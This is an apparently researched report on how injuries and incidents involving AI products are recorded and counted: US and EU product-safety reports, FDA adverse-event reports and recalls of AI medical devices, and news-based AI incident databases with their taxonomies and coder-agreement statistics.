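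The statute is less clear than the speech. It defines a risk of injury as a risk of "death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness", and someone could argue that this includes serious mental illness. Feldman argues that this reading would be a novel expansion of the agency's powers. That plausibly describes how the agency has behaved for fifty years, but it does not settle whether the definition covers mental illness.

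The limit on physical harm may matter more. Suppose a child follows the panda's directions, finds a knife and cuts a hand. Talking is how the panda operates, but the knife made the cut, so lawyers could argue about whether the toy proximately caused the injury. The emergency room coordinator would record a knife as the product involved. The panda would enter the record only if the parent knew about the conversation and mentioned it.

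Feldman also said that the agency's injury and incident data contained no evidence that putting AI into toys had hurt children. Those data would probably look much the same if a few dozen children had been hurt, because they have no field for AI, include few cases for any new product and don't cover psychological harm. Feldman's statement may still well be true, and such injuries may be rare.

### Accident notices and public alerts in the EU

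Under the EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, an accident can itself trigger a duty to report. A manufacturer that learns its product has caused a death or serious harm to someone's health must notify the authorities of the country where the accident happened without undue delay, through an online portal called the Safety Business Gateway. The notice must identify the product and describe the circumstances of the accident, if the manufacturer knows them.

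This duty requires a manufacturer to decide, at least to some extent, whether its product was responsible for an accident before reporting it. The regulation refers to an accident "caused by" a product, then defines the reportable event more loosely as one "associated with" its use. A cautious manufacturer would report that someone fell over its robot mower, while another might decide that the mower did not cause the fall. Manufacturers must separately report products they believe are dangerous, even if no accident has occurred. Neither kind of report is routinely made public.

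Safety Gate is a public website of alerts from national authorities about dangerous products and the measures taken against them. The European Commission counted 4,137 alerts for 2024, nearly twice as many as in 2022. An alert describes the product and its type of risk, such as choking, fire or chemical exposure. Like the American recall notices, the alerts have no standard field for AI.

The concept of harm is broader in European law. The regulation's recitals use a definition of health that includes mental well-being, and they list depression, loss of sleep and risks to children's development among the possible effects of new technology. Recitals explain a regulation's aims but do not create duties on their own. Under the binding text, companies must consider a product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities" when they assess its safety. The EU's new toy regulation goes further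 and requires toys to be safe for children's mental health, but it will not apply until August 2030.

Even under the earlier law, a 2019 European alert led to the recall of a children's GPS watch, the Enox Safe-KID-One, although nobody had reported an injury. Iceland reported the watch because its app exchanged data with a server without encryption. A stranger could have found out where a child was or made the watch call a number the stranger chose. The alert classified the risk as serious, a finding Enox disputed. Under Feldman's interpretation, CPSC would probably have left the watch to another agency, because the danger came from what a stranger might do with the data.

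It is unclear in both the US and the EU whether software alone is a product. US product safety law covers an "article" or its component part, while the EU regulation covers "any item". Software inside a device counts in practice because a fault in it can make the device dangerous. A chatbot app downloaded to a phone does not clearly fit either definition, although the EU's new product liability law expressly includes software.

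| Record | Does software count as a product? | Does psychological harm count? | Is there a field for AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 15(b) reports | Inside a device; a separate app is doubtful | Not on CPSC's current interpretation | No |
| SaferProducts.gov | Inside a device; a separate app is doubtful | People can describe it, but CPSC may not publish the report | No, only the narrative |
| NEISS | Coded as the device that contains it | Not normally | No, only the narrative |
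| EU accident notices | Inside a device; a separate app is doubtful | Arguably, if the effect on health is serious | The regulation requires none |
| Safety Gate alerts | Inside a device; a separate app is doubtful | Possibly | No |

### What recall notices give as the hazard

A search of American recalls for "robot" turns up mostly ordinary hazards. In March 2023 STIHL recalled the docking stations that charge its self-steering iMOW robotic mowers. Justia's *Recalls*, a web copy of the notices, lists the reason as a fire hazard. A November 2026 entry in CPSC's *Recall List* concerns "magnetic robot toys", apparently because a child could swallow the magnets.

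A search for "robot" would miss the more relevant case of the Nest Protect, an internet-connected smoke alarm that owners could silence by waving a hand underneath it. In 2014 Nest Labs found that the alarm might mistake other movements for a wave and stay quiet during a fire. Although nobody had reported an injury, the company recalled about 440,000 alarms and disabled the feature with an automatic update.

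The official hazard was a failure to sound an alert. This describes the danger to a family well, but it would also fit a dead battery or a broken speaker. The notice also described how the wave feature could activate by accident, so a careful reader could tell that the alarm had misread its surroundings. The notice did not record whether the alarm used a rule written by an engineer or a model trained on examples, and the distinction made no difference to the recall.

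As with cars, a recall is good evidence that someone has acknowledged a hazard, but the number of recalls is much weaker evidence about safety. NYPIRG's *Toyland Report 2025* (2025) points out that the number depends on enforcement, on how many incidents people report and on whether companies cooperate, since virtually all recalls are voluntary. Feldman described 2025 as a record year with 542 recalls and safety warnings, while Product Safety Letter put the recalls alone at a record 422. The other 120 were presumably warnings, which the agency can issue when a company refuses to recall a product or doesn't respond. If more companies cooperated, recalls could therefore rise without any increase in the number of dangerous products sold.

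The number of units recalled does not measure harm. Peloton recalled about 125,000 Tread+ treadmills in 2021, after the machine had killed a child and injured other people. Nest's smoke alarm recall covered more than three times as many units, although the alarm had no known victims. To compare the risks, an analyst would need to know how many hours people ran on the treadmills and how many fires occurred in homes with the alarms, but neither recall notice had to include those figures.

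## Medical device reports and recalls

In the US, a hospital must tell the maker of a medical device if the device may have seriously injured a patient. It has no general duty to tell a toy's maker when it treats a child hurt by a talking toy. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, collects reports of device-related events in a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). The agency receives several hundred thousand device reports a year.

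### Who has to report

The FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* sets different duties for companies and for the places that treat patients.

| Reporter | Death | Serious injury | Malfunction | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | To the FDA | To the FDA | To the FDA, if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury | 30 days, or 5 working days if the danger requires urgent action |
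| Importer | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the manufacturer, under the same test | 30 days |
| Hospital, nursing home or outpatient facility | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the manufacturer, or to the FDA if the maker is unknown | No duty | 10 working days |
| Doctors, patients and others | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | None |

The duty to report applies once information "reasonably suggests" that the device may have caused or contributed to the harm, even without proof that the device was at fault. Mistakes by the user count too.

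Near misses can enter MAUDE as malfunctions, but often only if someone complains to the manufacturer. Suppose a radiologist notices that a program has outlined the wrong organ and ignores the outline. The hospital has no duty to report this, and a doctor's office has no reporting duties. The manufacturer must evaluate any complaint it receives, but the radiologist may never make one.

Since August 2018, the FDA has also let some manufacturers send quarterly summaries of malfunctions instead of individual reports, so one entry in the database may represent many malfunctions. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 552 of 903 AI devices were eligible for summary reporting.

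### What a report contains

A MAUDE report includes the names of the device and its manufacturer, the dates of the event and the report, and an event type, usually death, injury or malfunction. According to *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, a study of 14 years of these reports, they also contain two narratives, one explaining what happened and the other giving the manufacturer's comments and any follow-up. The manufacturer's narrative is an advantage over most injury records, because the company may have examined the device or its logs. But the company may also be sued over the event, so its account may not be impartial.

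The FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience* warns that its reports alone cannot establish how often an event happens, whether it is becoming more common or which of two devices is safer. Many events go unreported, and the agency doesn't know how often people use each device. The FDA also says that a report may be inaccurate or biased, that the cause of an event is hard to confirm unless someone has examined the device, and that filing a report is not necessarily an admission of fault.

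In March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System, which was due to replace MAUDE by the end of May. Chen's *FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS)* (2026), a trade guide from June, describes the replacement as complete. According to *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, the new system should make searches easier and give access to reports back to 1986, whereas MAUDE's search page covers only ten years. Companies' reporting duties stay the same.

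### Matching reports to AI devices

Reports do not indicate whether the device used AI. *A Medical Device Manufacturer's First Introduction* (Boldrick and Fitzgerald, 2026) lists 14 ways to search MAUDE, including by brand, model number and type of problem, but none identifies AI. The code for software problems covers ordinary programs as well as AI.

Researchers therefore start from the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices and search for reports about the devices on it. The September 2026 update has 1,614 entries, about three-quarters of them in radiology, according to the technology vendor IntuitionLabs. The FDA finds these devices mainly by looking for AI-related terms in their public summaries and classifications, and says the list is not comprehensive. If a device's summary doesn't mention AI, studies may miss the reports about it.

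The list may also contain devices that don't belong there. In *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026) checked the documents of some listed devices and doubted that the FDA had classified them correctly. They could not tell what threshold the agency used. In many countries the manufacturer decides whether to describe its device as AI, so marketing decisions can affect safety statistics.

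Matching by name causes further errors. Ren and colleagues searched for the same devices in safety notices from 18 European countries and found 909 matches, but only 179 remained after they removed duplicates and notices that concerned only accessories. A search can also miss reports if a company has changed its name or sells the device under another brand.

Even a perfect match identifies the device but not the part that failed. An ultrasound machine may use a learned model to measure the heart, but a report that its cable overheated would still count as a report about an AI device. A manufacturer may also add AI to a device that has been on sale for years, so an analyst who matches by name alone would include accidents from before the device had any AI.

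### What the adverse event studies found

In one of the first studies to use this approach, David Lyell and colleagues at Macquarie University in Australia read 266 reports on machine-learning devices from 2015 to October 2021. About two-thirds described a hazard that could have hurt someone, while 16% described actual harm. The most common problem, in 82% of events, was with the data going into the device, such as a poor image. Algorithm errors were much less common.

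Lyell and colleagues also found that 93% of events involved problems with the device and 7% involved problems with how people used it. The use problems were about four times as likely to involve harm. Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* gives the example of people whose home heart monitors showed a normal rhythm during a heart attack. The monitors could not detect heart attacks and were not meant to, but some users delayed seeking care because of the result.

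The fourfold difference probably exaggerates the danger of misuse. Manufacturers must report many malfunctions that hurt nobody, which lowers the share of reported device problems that involve harm. A user's mistake that hurts nobody will often go unreported. Device problems were also so much more common that, going by these percentages, they still accounted for roughly three-quarters of the harmful events.

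*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) covered a longer period, 2010 to 2023, and linked 943 reports to a set of 823 AI devices. Two products accounted for 594 of the reports, or 63%. One was a laboratory system that identifies microbes, and the other was Dario, a blood glucose meter that works with a phone app.

Babic and colleagues also say that fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. This is hard to reconcile with their breakdown by device type, in which the four largest types account for only 82%. The reports are clearly concentrated in a few products, but 63% for the top two is the safer figure to quote.

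Neither product's reports reveal much about AI. The microbe system compares test results with a library of known profiles, and many of its errors seemed to come from gaps in that library. Many of the Dario reports attributed the problem to the user, in one case for using expired test strips. Babic and colleagues warn against concluding that either product is unusually bad, since their makers may be more diligent about reporting. A system for monitoring hospital patients remotely had only two reports, but both were of failures to send emergency alerts.

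The event types can mislead as well. Two of the 943 reports had the type "death", and both concerned Dario users. The company later learned that one death was unrelated to the meter. In the other case, the family said the user had many health complications and gave no indication that the meter was involved. A count based on event type alone would include both as deaths from AI devices, though an analyst who read the narratives would probably exclude them.

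Many reports also lacked basic facts. The event date was missing from 32% of them, compared with 22% of reports on medical devices in general, and the reporter's occupation was missing from 30%, compared with 13%. None gave the location of the event. Location matters more for AI than for a hip implant, because a model that works well in one hospital may do badly in another with different patients.

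In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) found 489 reports for 691 AI devices. Babic and colleagues found about twice as many reports, although their list of devices was only a fifth longer. The periods may differ somewhat, but much of the gap probably comes from how each team matched reports to devices. All 489 reports concerned 36 of the devices. The other 655 may have worked well, or they may have failed in ways that people rarely report.

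### The TruDi reports

The best-known dispute over these reports concerns the TruDi Navigation System, which guides surgeons during sinus operations. In 2021 Acclarent, then a unit of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added a machine-learning algorithm to it. The device had by then been on the market for about three years, according to the February 2026 Reuters investigation *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*.

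Modern Diplomacy's *As AI Enters Surgery, Reports Mount of Complications and Mistakes* (2026), a summary of the investigation, says reports rose sharply after the change, covering at least 100 malfunctions and injuries by November 2025. At least ten people were reportedly injured. The events included strokes, punctured skulls and leaks of the fluid around the brain. Two patients who had strokes have sued in Texas, claiming that the AI contributed to their injuries.

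Johnson & Johnson referred questions to Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024. In the Reuters article as republished by Tuoi Tre News, Integra argued that the reports showed only that surgeons were using TruDi during operations that went wrong. It said there was no credible evidence that TruDi or its AI had caused any of the alleged injuries. MedBound Times reported that Acclarent denied the allegations and said it had only distributed the device, not designed or manufactured it. Reuters could not verify the claims in the lawsuits.

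As Integra says, the reports don't prove cause, but the reporting rule implies that they are stronger evidence than the company's description suggests. A manufacturer must report an injury when information reasonably suggests that the device may have contributed to it. The device's presence in the room is not enough to require a report. However, the two Dario deaths show that companies sometimes report events even when they have little reason to suspect the device.

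The rise in reports is also weak evidence against the AI, because surgeons may have used TruDi in more operations after 2021. Testing this would require the number of operations before and after the change and the software version in each report. It would also help to know whether the surgeon had the AI feature switched on.

### Recalls and clinical validation

A recall is stronger evidence than a report, because a company or the FDA has concluded that something is wrong with the device. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), a research letter in *JAMA Health Forum*, examined 950 AI devices the FDA had authorized through November 2024. MedTech Dive reports that 60 of them were associated with 182 recall events, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of recalls came within a year of authorization.

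The number of recalls depends on what the analyst counts. Suppose one software fault affects three scanners, and the FDA issues two recall numbers that each cover all three. An analyst could count one recall event, two recall numbers, three recalled devices or six device-recall pairs. The research letter reports these counts separately, and a comparison with another study is valid only if both use the same type of count. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the letter's numbers.

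The letter's main finding was that devices without clinical validation, or tests of their performance on real patients' cases, were more likely to be recalled. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This often requires no clinical trial. Less testing could leave more faults undiscovered, but the devices without validation may also differ from others in ways that affect recalls.

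Ren and colleagues looked at some of those differences among their 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled by the end of August 2024. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for devices with one. The gap was larger between devices that combined software with hardware (12.1%) and software alone (2.1%). Hardware adds parts that can break, so some of these recalls may have had nothing to do with AI.

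The statistical model adjusted for this and other characteristics. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, the estimated chance of recall within a year was 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one. This gap is much smaller than the gap between the raw percentages, and the uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely. Clinical studies may still prevent recalls, but these data are only weak evidence of how much.

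Ren and colleagues' data also don't quite support their statement that problems with how people used the devices "most often triggered recalls". Of the 43 recalled devices, 12 had at least one report or safety notice describing a use problem, compared with 11 for software problems and 10 for wrong output. But a device could have all three, and a reported problem need not be the reason for the recall. Some people may even have filed reports because they had heard about the recall.

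The two studies also report different totals for recalled devices. The research letter found 17 more than Ren and colleagues did, although its list of devices was only 47 longer. New devices are unlikely to explain the whole difference. The teams probably matched recalls to devices differently, or one of them searched for recalls up to a later date.

### Why a missed diagnosis is hard to report

A software error that contributes to a missed diagnosis is harder to notice than a broken surgical instrument, which everyone in the operating room can see, and it leaves no pieces for the hospital to send to the manufacturer. Suppose a program fails to mark a small tumor on a chest scan, the radiologist agrees that the scan is clear, and a different hospital finds the cancer 14 months later. Before the case can be reported to the FDA, someone has to look at the old scan again and see that the tumor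 was visible. They then have to find out what the program had shown, decide that it may have influenced the radiologist, and conclude that the delay seriously harmed the patient.

Most people would stop long before that. The radiologist signed the report, so the hospital will probably treat the case as a clinical error, if it notices the error at all. The program may not have kept a record of its output. Even a doctor who remembers that the program also missed the tumor may see no reason to report the program's error, since the radiologist made the final decision.

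There is good evidence that clinicians accept wrong answers from AI. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes an experiment in which 457 clinicians diagnosed written cases with the help of AI. When the researchers made the AI systematically biased, the clinicians' accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations of the AI's advice did not significantly reduce the drop. In a real hospital, those extra mistakes would appear in patients' records as the clinicians' own diagnoses.

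Sebin and Karaman Sebin also cite a study of a language model that advised staff in 16 Kenyan clinics. Reviewers judged that the model had made an actively harmful recommendation in 115 of 1,469 visits, and 67 of these recommendations ended up in the final notes. Someone who read only the notes might not know that a recommendation had come from a model. But a later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in how often treatment failed, and the researchers attributed no serious harm to the model. The number of harmful recommendations is therefore a poor measure of how many patients were injured.

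A missed diagnosis occasionally reaches MAUDE. In January 2019 a patient had a negative result from HeartFlow, a service that analyzes heart scans. The patient later developed serious chest pain, and a new scan showed that the first result had been wrong. HeartFlow reported an injury but concluded that one of its analysts, not the software, had made the mistake. Babic and colleagues consider "injury" the wrong label because the device did not cause the harm. But human error can also make an event reportable, so HeartFlow may well have been right to file the report. The event type records only what happened to the patient, so readers have to look for the cause in the narrative.

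Some failures cannot be detected from a single report. Babic and colleagues imagine a program that estimates an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, when only 30 of them have it. The program is badly wrong, but no individual result proves it, because an 80% chance leaves room for a patient to be healthy. Similarly, if a manufacturer says its program finds 90% of tumors, doctors should expect it to miss one in ten. They could not tell from one missed tumor whether the miss rate had risen to two in ten.

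To find a pattern of errors, someone has to compare many of a model's results with what later happened to the patients. Researchers did this in one study that Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite, and found that a model used across the US veterans' health system was producing more false alarms over time. Few manufacturers do such work before a device goes on sale. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials and publications on every AI device the FDA had cleared through December 5, 2025, and found only three evaluated on outcomes such as death or hospital readmission.

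Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers send the FDA a quarterly update if they have retrained a model or changed where it is used. Sebin and Karaman Sebin would add fields to incident reports for the software version, the AI's output, what the user did in response and, where possible, how much the device had been used. An investigator could use those fields to distinguish a wrong answer that a doctor accepted from one that a doctor overruled, but they would not help with errors that nobody notices.

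Checking how devices perform in hospitals could find some of those errors. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to monitor devices that use generative AI after they go on sale. In November the patient safety nonprofit ECRI said it would work with the agency to track AI devices in hospitals (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026), but it was still looking for hospitals to help develop the method. Its representative, Marcus Schabacker, urged hospitals that buy AI devices to decide how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline.

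## AI incident databases built from news reports

In August 2026 an Australian broadcaster reported that an AI note-taking program had put a false claim of illegal drug use into a patient's medical record. The AI Incident Database lists the case as incident 1695 on its front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*. The listing required no proof of physical injury and no filing from the clinic or the software company. A *press-based database* like this one can include kinds of AI and harm that no regulator tracks, but an entry rarely contains more than the reporters found out.

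### Who decides what goes in

The AI Incident Database opened in 2020. Members of the public submit news stories, and human editors decide whether each story describes a new incident or belongs to an existing one. To qualify, an event must involve alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment, with an AI system "implicated". An allegation in a lawsuit can be enough, without proof that the AI caused the harm. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes a separate category, "issues", for harms that have not happened yet or that nobody has detected.

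By September 2026 the database's numbering had reached incident 1,697 and report 7,977. Some numbers may be unused, but the collection has probably more than doubled since August 2024, when it held 721 incidents. The numbers follow the order of entry, so a high number does not necessarily mean the event was recent. Incident 1,690, for example, was one of the newest entries that September but concerns a police officer's arrest in 2022.

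The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which opened in 2023, uses software for most of this work. A commercial service called Event Registry follows news worldwide and uses machine learning to group stories into incidents and label the harm (Ledford, 2025, *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*). In 2024 each entry took its headline and summary from the outlet with the most web traffic. Recent entries have a summary and an explanation of why the event counts, both generated by AI.

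Those explanations show how loosely the software can apply the OECD's definitions. In May 2025 the monitor created two entries three days apart that apparently concern the same humanoid robot. The OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025) attributes the robot's thrashing to a fault in its balancing software. The OECD's *Violent AI Robot Incident in a Chinese Factory* (2025) describes a "rogue" machine trying to free itself. Neither summary mentions an injured person, so both events look like hazards under those definitions, yet both explanations count the danger to workers as injury. The second entry mentions damaged property, which might have justified calling it an incident even without an injury.

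The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026) combines several breakdowns during preparations for two events. The software classified the entry as an incident because a robot had damaged itself, which counted as property damage.

AIAAIC stands for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies. People choose its entries, as they do for the AI Incident Database, but its scope is wider and can include incidents involving programs that follow fixed rules. Each entry has a written summary, links to sources, and fields for the system, its developer, its deployer (the organization that used it) and the response.

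| Database | Who decides what goes in | Scope | Recent size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Human editors, working from public submissions | Alleged harm or near harm involving AI | Incident numbers up to 1,697 |
| OECD monitor | Software that groups and classifies news | AI incidents and hazards | 7,027 entries |
| AIAAIC | Human curators | Incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms or automation | 1,478 entries |

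The last two sizes come from Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, who took 9,705 entries from the three databases without removing duplicates between them. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, removed duplicates and hazards, which left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026. Of these, 6,129 appeared only in the OECD monitor, so any trend in the combined data depends heavily on how that monitor's software sorts the news.

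A large share of the entries are not accidents. Allmendinger and colleagues classified 43% of the 9,001 incidents as malicious use, such as fraud and deepfakes, and only 13% as failures or limitations of AI systems. In MIT's *incident overview*, a set of charts based on the AI Incident Database, a language model tagged about half the incidents as intentional. The database's own listing labels 416 of 988 incidents (42%) as intentional, a figure presumably from a different date. Anyone studying AI accidents has to remove these cases first.

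### One victim or thousands

Paeth and colleagues reviewed more than 750 incidents in the AI Incident Database and found four recurring problems, three of which affect what counts as one incident.

Some harms have no clear beginning or end. The Dutch government wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody can date precisely when the faulty parts entered the process, and the harm continued after the accusations, since many children went into foster care. The database has one entry for the whole scandal. It could have had one for each family, and those entries would have outnumbered all the others in the collection.

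A system can also repeat the same failure many times. The database has separate entries for individual crashes involving the same car models, but only one for a federal investigation into Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents. News stories about such investigations often describe the crashes only as a group, so the editors cannot list them separately. The problem is worse for a chatbot with millions of users, because even a rare error could affect thousands of people.

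The editors' partial solution is the *variant*, an event with the same causes, similar harm and the same AI system as an incident already on file. They list variants under the first incident and do not require separate press coverage for them. This avoids filling the database with near-identical entries, but it makes the number of incidents a poor measure of how often a known failure recurs.

The third problem is harm to society as a whole. One entry is about research suggesting that YouTube recommended more videos about election fraud to users who already doubted the result. It is unclear whether any individual viewer was a victim. Paeth and colleagues include such cases but consider them the hardest to analyze or compare with others.

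Allmendinger and colleagues had to settle the same questions before they could combine the databases. They counted each harmful event or continuous episode as one incident, including any later lawsuits, fines and recalls. Software first grouped records that were dated within 45 days of each other and used similar words. The researchers then used a language model to decide which records in each group described the same event. They had it keep records separate when a match was uncertain, because a wrong match would delete a real incident. The total of 9,001 is therefore more likely to include some duplicates than to have lost real events.

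Dates are uncertain too. In cases where Allmendinger and colleagues could establish when the harm began, the date in the database was a median of 117 days later, and in a quarter of them it was at least 485 days later. For example, the OECD's entry *Tesla Factory Robot Attacks Engineer, Causing Serious Injury* (2023) is dated December 2023, when the press reported the injury, but the injury happened in 2021. A chart of incidents per year can therefore show when stories came out instead of when people got hurt. In its explanation for the Tesla entry, the software also describes the robot as "likely AI-enabled or automated", which is a guess, but then classifies the event as an AI incident without qualification.

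### The CSET and GMF taxonomies

The fourth problem Paeth and colleagues describe is that outsiders often can't find out which model a system used or how many people it affected. Even the company may not know, if its logs are incomplete or destroyed. Annotators use two taxonomies, each a fixed set of questions about an incident, to extract what they can from the press accounts.

The first comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and is mainly about harm. Annotators decide whether the harm was tangible, meaning an observable injury, loss or damage, or intangible, such as a violation of rights. They also separate actual harm from near misses and from harm that might occur later. An early version, CSETv0, asks what kind of failure occurred:

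- **Specification:** the system's behavior did not match what its designer or operator wanted.
- **Robustness:** the system acted unsafely because of something in its surroundings or its inputs.
- **Assurance:** people could not adequately monitor or control the system while it was running.

CSETv0 also classifies a system's autonomy as high if no human takes part in the action, medium if a human oversees the action, and low if the system only advises a human who then acts.

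CSETv1, the taxonomy's second version, can reveal entries in the AI Incident Database that arguably do not belong there. The entry *Robot kills worker at German Volkswagen plant* lists Volkswagen as having allegedly developed and deployed "an AI system" that harmed a robotics consultant, but the CSET annotator wrote "no AI linked to the robot". *Worker killed by robot in welding accident at car parts factory* has the same contradiction, with a note that there was no AI in the system. Both entries remain in the database, with 27 and 12 news reports attached. An analyst who searched for fatal robot accidents and skipped the notes would count both as deaths caused by AI. Most incidents have no such note, because annotators had applied the CSET taxonomy to only 214 of them by 2024.

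The second taxonomy, Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF), covers the technical causes of incidents. Pittaras and McGregor, in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, designed it for cases where outsiders rarely know the exact cause. Annotators record what the system was for, what technology it used and what technical fault led to the harm. They can usually tell the goal from a news story, but they can identify the technology less often and the fault hardly ever.

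GMF annotators mark each answer as "known" or "potential". They also save the supporting passage from the news report and explain their reasoning, so that someone else can later upgrade a potential cause to a known one or reject it. If the report has too little detail, annotators can use the AI Incident Database to see how others labeled similar incidents. This is a reasonable way to fill gaps, but several incidents could end up with the same "potential" cause because one annotator's guess influenced the next.

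A 2023 death in South Korea shows why the distinction is useful. According to a headline in the AI Incident Database, an industrial robot crushed a man after it "mistook him for a box of vegetables". An annotator could enter a recognition error as a potential cause. But the same story reports that the man had been inspecting a problem with the robot's sensor, so a hardware fault is also plausible.

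GMF has a narrower scope than the database. For example, a deepfake used for fraud may come from software that worked as intended, so the annotator has no technical failure to record. By 2024, annotators had applied GMF to 188 incidents.

### A warehouse accident and its labels

Accounts of a single accident can differ, as in Incident 2 of the AI Incident Database. According to most of its 17 news reports, a robot at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent on December 5, 2018. The fumes sent 24 workers to the hospital, one in critical condition, and 30 more received treatment at the scene. Amazon referred to "an automated machine". A video caption in two of the reports said that the can fell off a shelf. Both versions could be true, since a robot might have punctured the can after it fell.

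| Label | Who chose it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Type of failure (CSETv0) | Human annotators | Unknown or unclear |
| Level of autonomy (CSETv0) | Human annotators | Unknown or unclear |
| Main cause (MIT) | Language model | AI |
| Type of risk (MIT) | Language model | Lack of capability or robustness |
| Type of risk (Allmendinger and colleagues) | Language model | Lack of robustness |
| Maker of the machine (Allmendinger and colleagues) | Language model | Unknown |

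The CSET annotators were right to be cautious, because a machine that repeated a fixed movement could have punctured the can just as easily as one with a learned vision model. The AI Incident Database defines the main cause field as the entity "presented as" the main cause, so the label "AI" there records how the incident was reported rather than a finding about its cause. The entry's heading also lists Amazon as the system's alleged developer, while Allmendinger and colleagues' model found nothing in the articles to identify the maker.

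Annotators applied GMF to this incident as well. Under its rules, they could label a goal such as moving goods around the warehouse "known" from the press reports. They could label a technology such as computer vision only "potential", because "an automated machine" might not have used it. Any technical fault, such as a failure to detect an object in the way, would also be only "potential". Someone counting technical causes across the database would need to count "known" and "potential" labels separately, or this accident could be counted as evidence that vision models fail in warehouses.

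### How often coders agree

Paeth and colleagues found that clearer definitions and examples made CSET annotators' answers more consistent, but differences remained, partly because annotators bring their own cultural and personal experience. They did not publish an agreement rate. Two studies from 2026 did, using measures that allow for lucky matches. The best known is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

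Suppose two coders agree on 90% of incidents, but one answer is so common that they would agree on 80% by chance. Kappa is then (0.9 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8) = 0.5, a much weaker result than 90% agreement suggests. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance in a similar way. On both scales, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two people independently code 150 incidents involving children. Allmendinger and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 as their main coder and compared its coding with a person's and with that of a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5.

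| Coders | What they coded | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Two people (Jiao and colleagues) | Category of harm | α = 0.73 |
| | How the system failed | α = 0.67 |
| | Whether severe harm was plausible but unconfirmed | κ = 0.58 |
| A person and a language model (Allmendinger and colleagues) | All labels together | κ = 0.92 |
| Two language models (Allmendinger and colleagues) | Type of risk | κ = 0.88–0.90 |
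| | Who was harmed | κ = 0.76–0.83 |
| | Who deployed the system | κ = 0.66–0.84 |

Researchers commonly draw firm conclusions only when alpha is above 0.80, and treat conclusions as tentative when it is between 0.67 and 0.80. Jiao and colleagues therefore treat all their findings about how systems failed as provisional. The score is probably lower for failures than for harms because news stories usually describe the injury in more detail than the software.

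The table does not show that language models code incidents better than people do. The two teams used different categories and different incidents, and two models from the same company may make the same mistakes. Agreement measures only whether coders read the same articles the same way. Two coders can agree perfectly and both record the wrong cause if every article attributes a worker's mistake to the robot.

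Language models can also remove doubt expressed in the source. Popchanovska and colleagues had one model extract what companies and others did after each incident, and a second model check a sample against the original articles. The second model rated 325 of the 375 statements (87%) as faithful. Most of the others were missing a hedge or an attribution, which can turn "the company said it fixed the problem" into "the company fixed the problem". The errors were concentrated in articles not written in English.

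### Ledford's test of workplace coverage

Ledford searched the OECD monitor and the AI Incident Database on August 1, 2024, to find out whether a policymaker could use such databases to learn how AI harms workers in the United States.

The OECD monitor labels incidents that affect workers. For the United States from January 2023 to the day of the search, this label returned 600 incidents based on 6,744 news reports, an average of 11 each. The monitor classified 35% of these incidents as future threats, meaning harm that had not happened, compared with 25% of incidents in the whole database. Among worker-related entries about robots, sensors and computer hardware, the share was 53%.

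The label is also broad, covering people whose jobs AI changes or replaces and people who build AI systems, such as engineers working under pressure. Entertainment was prominent because Hollywood strikes over AI received heavy coverage. Workers were among those affected in 70% of the future threats in arts, entertainment and recreation. This probably reflects what journalists wrote about more than where workers faced the most danger.

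The AI Incident Database had no label for workers, so Ledford searched the text of the 3,545 news reports on all 721 incidents for seven terms. The search found 126 incidents. Ledford then read the matching reports and found that 57 incidents, or 8% of the database, involved harm or risk that AI had already brought to people at work. The study counted a case as labor-related if AI had replaced, disrupted or changed people's work or their prospects of safe employment. It excluded speculation, ordinary management disputes inside AI companies, and cases such as biased image searches for "CEO".

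| Search term | Incidents found | Labor-related |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 44 | 21 |
| Workplace | 37 | 22 |
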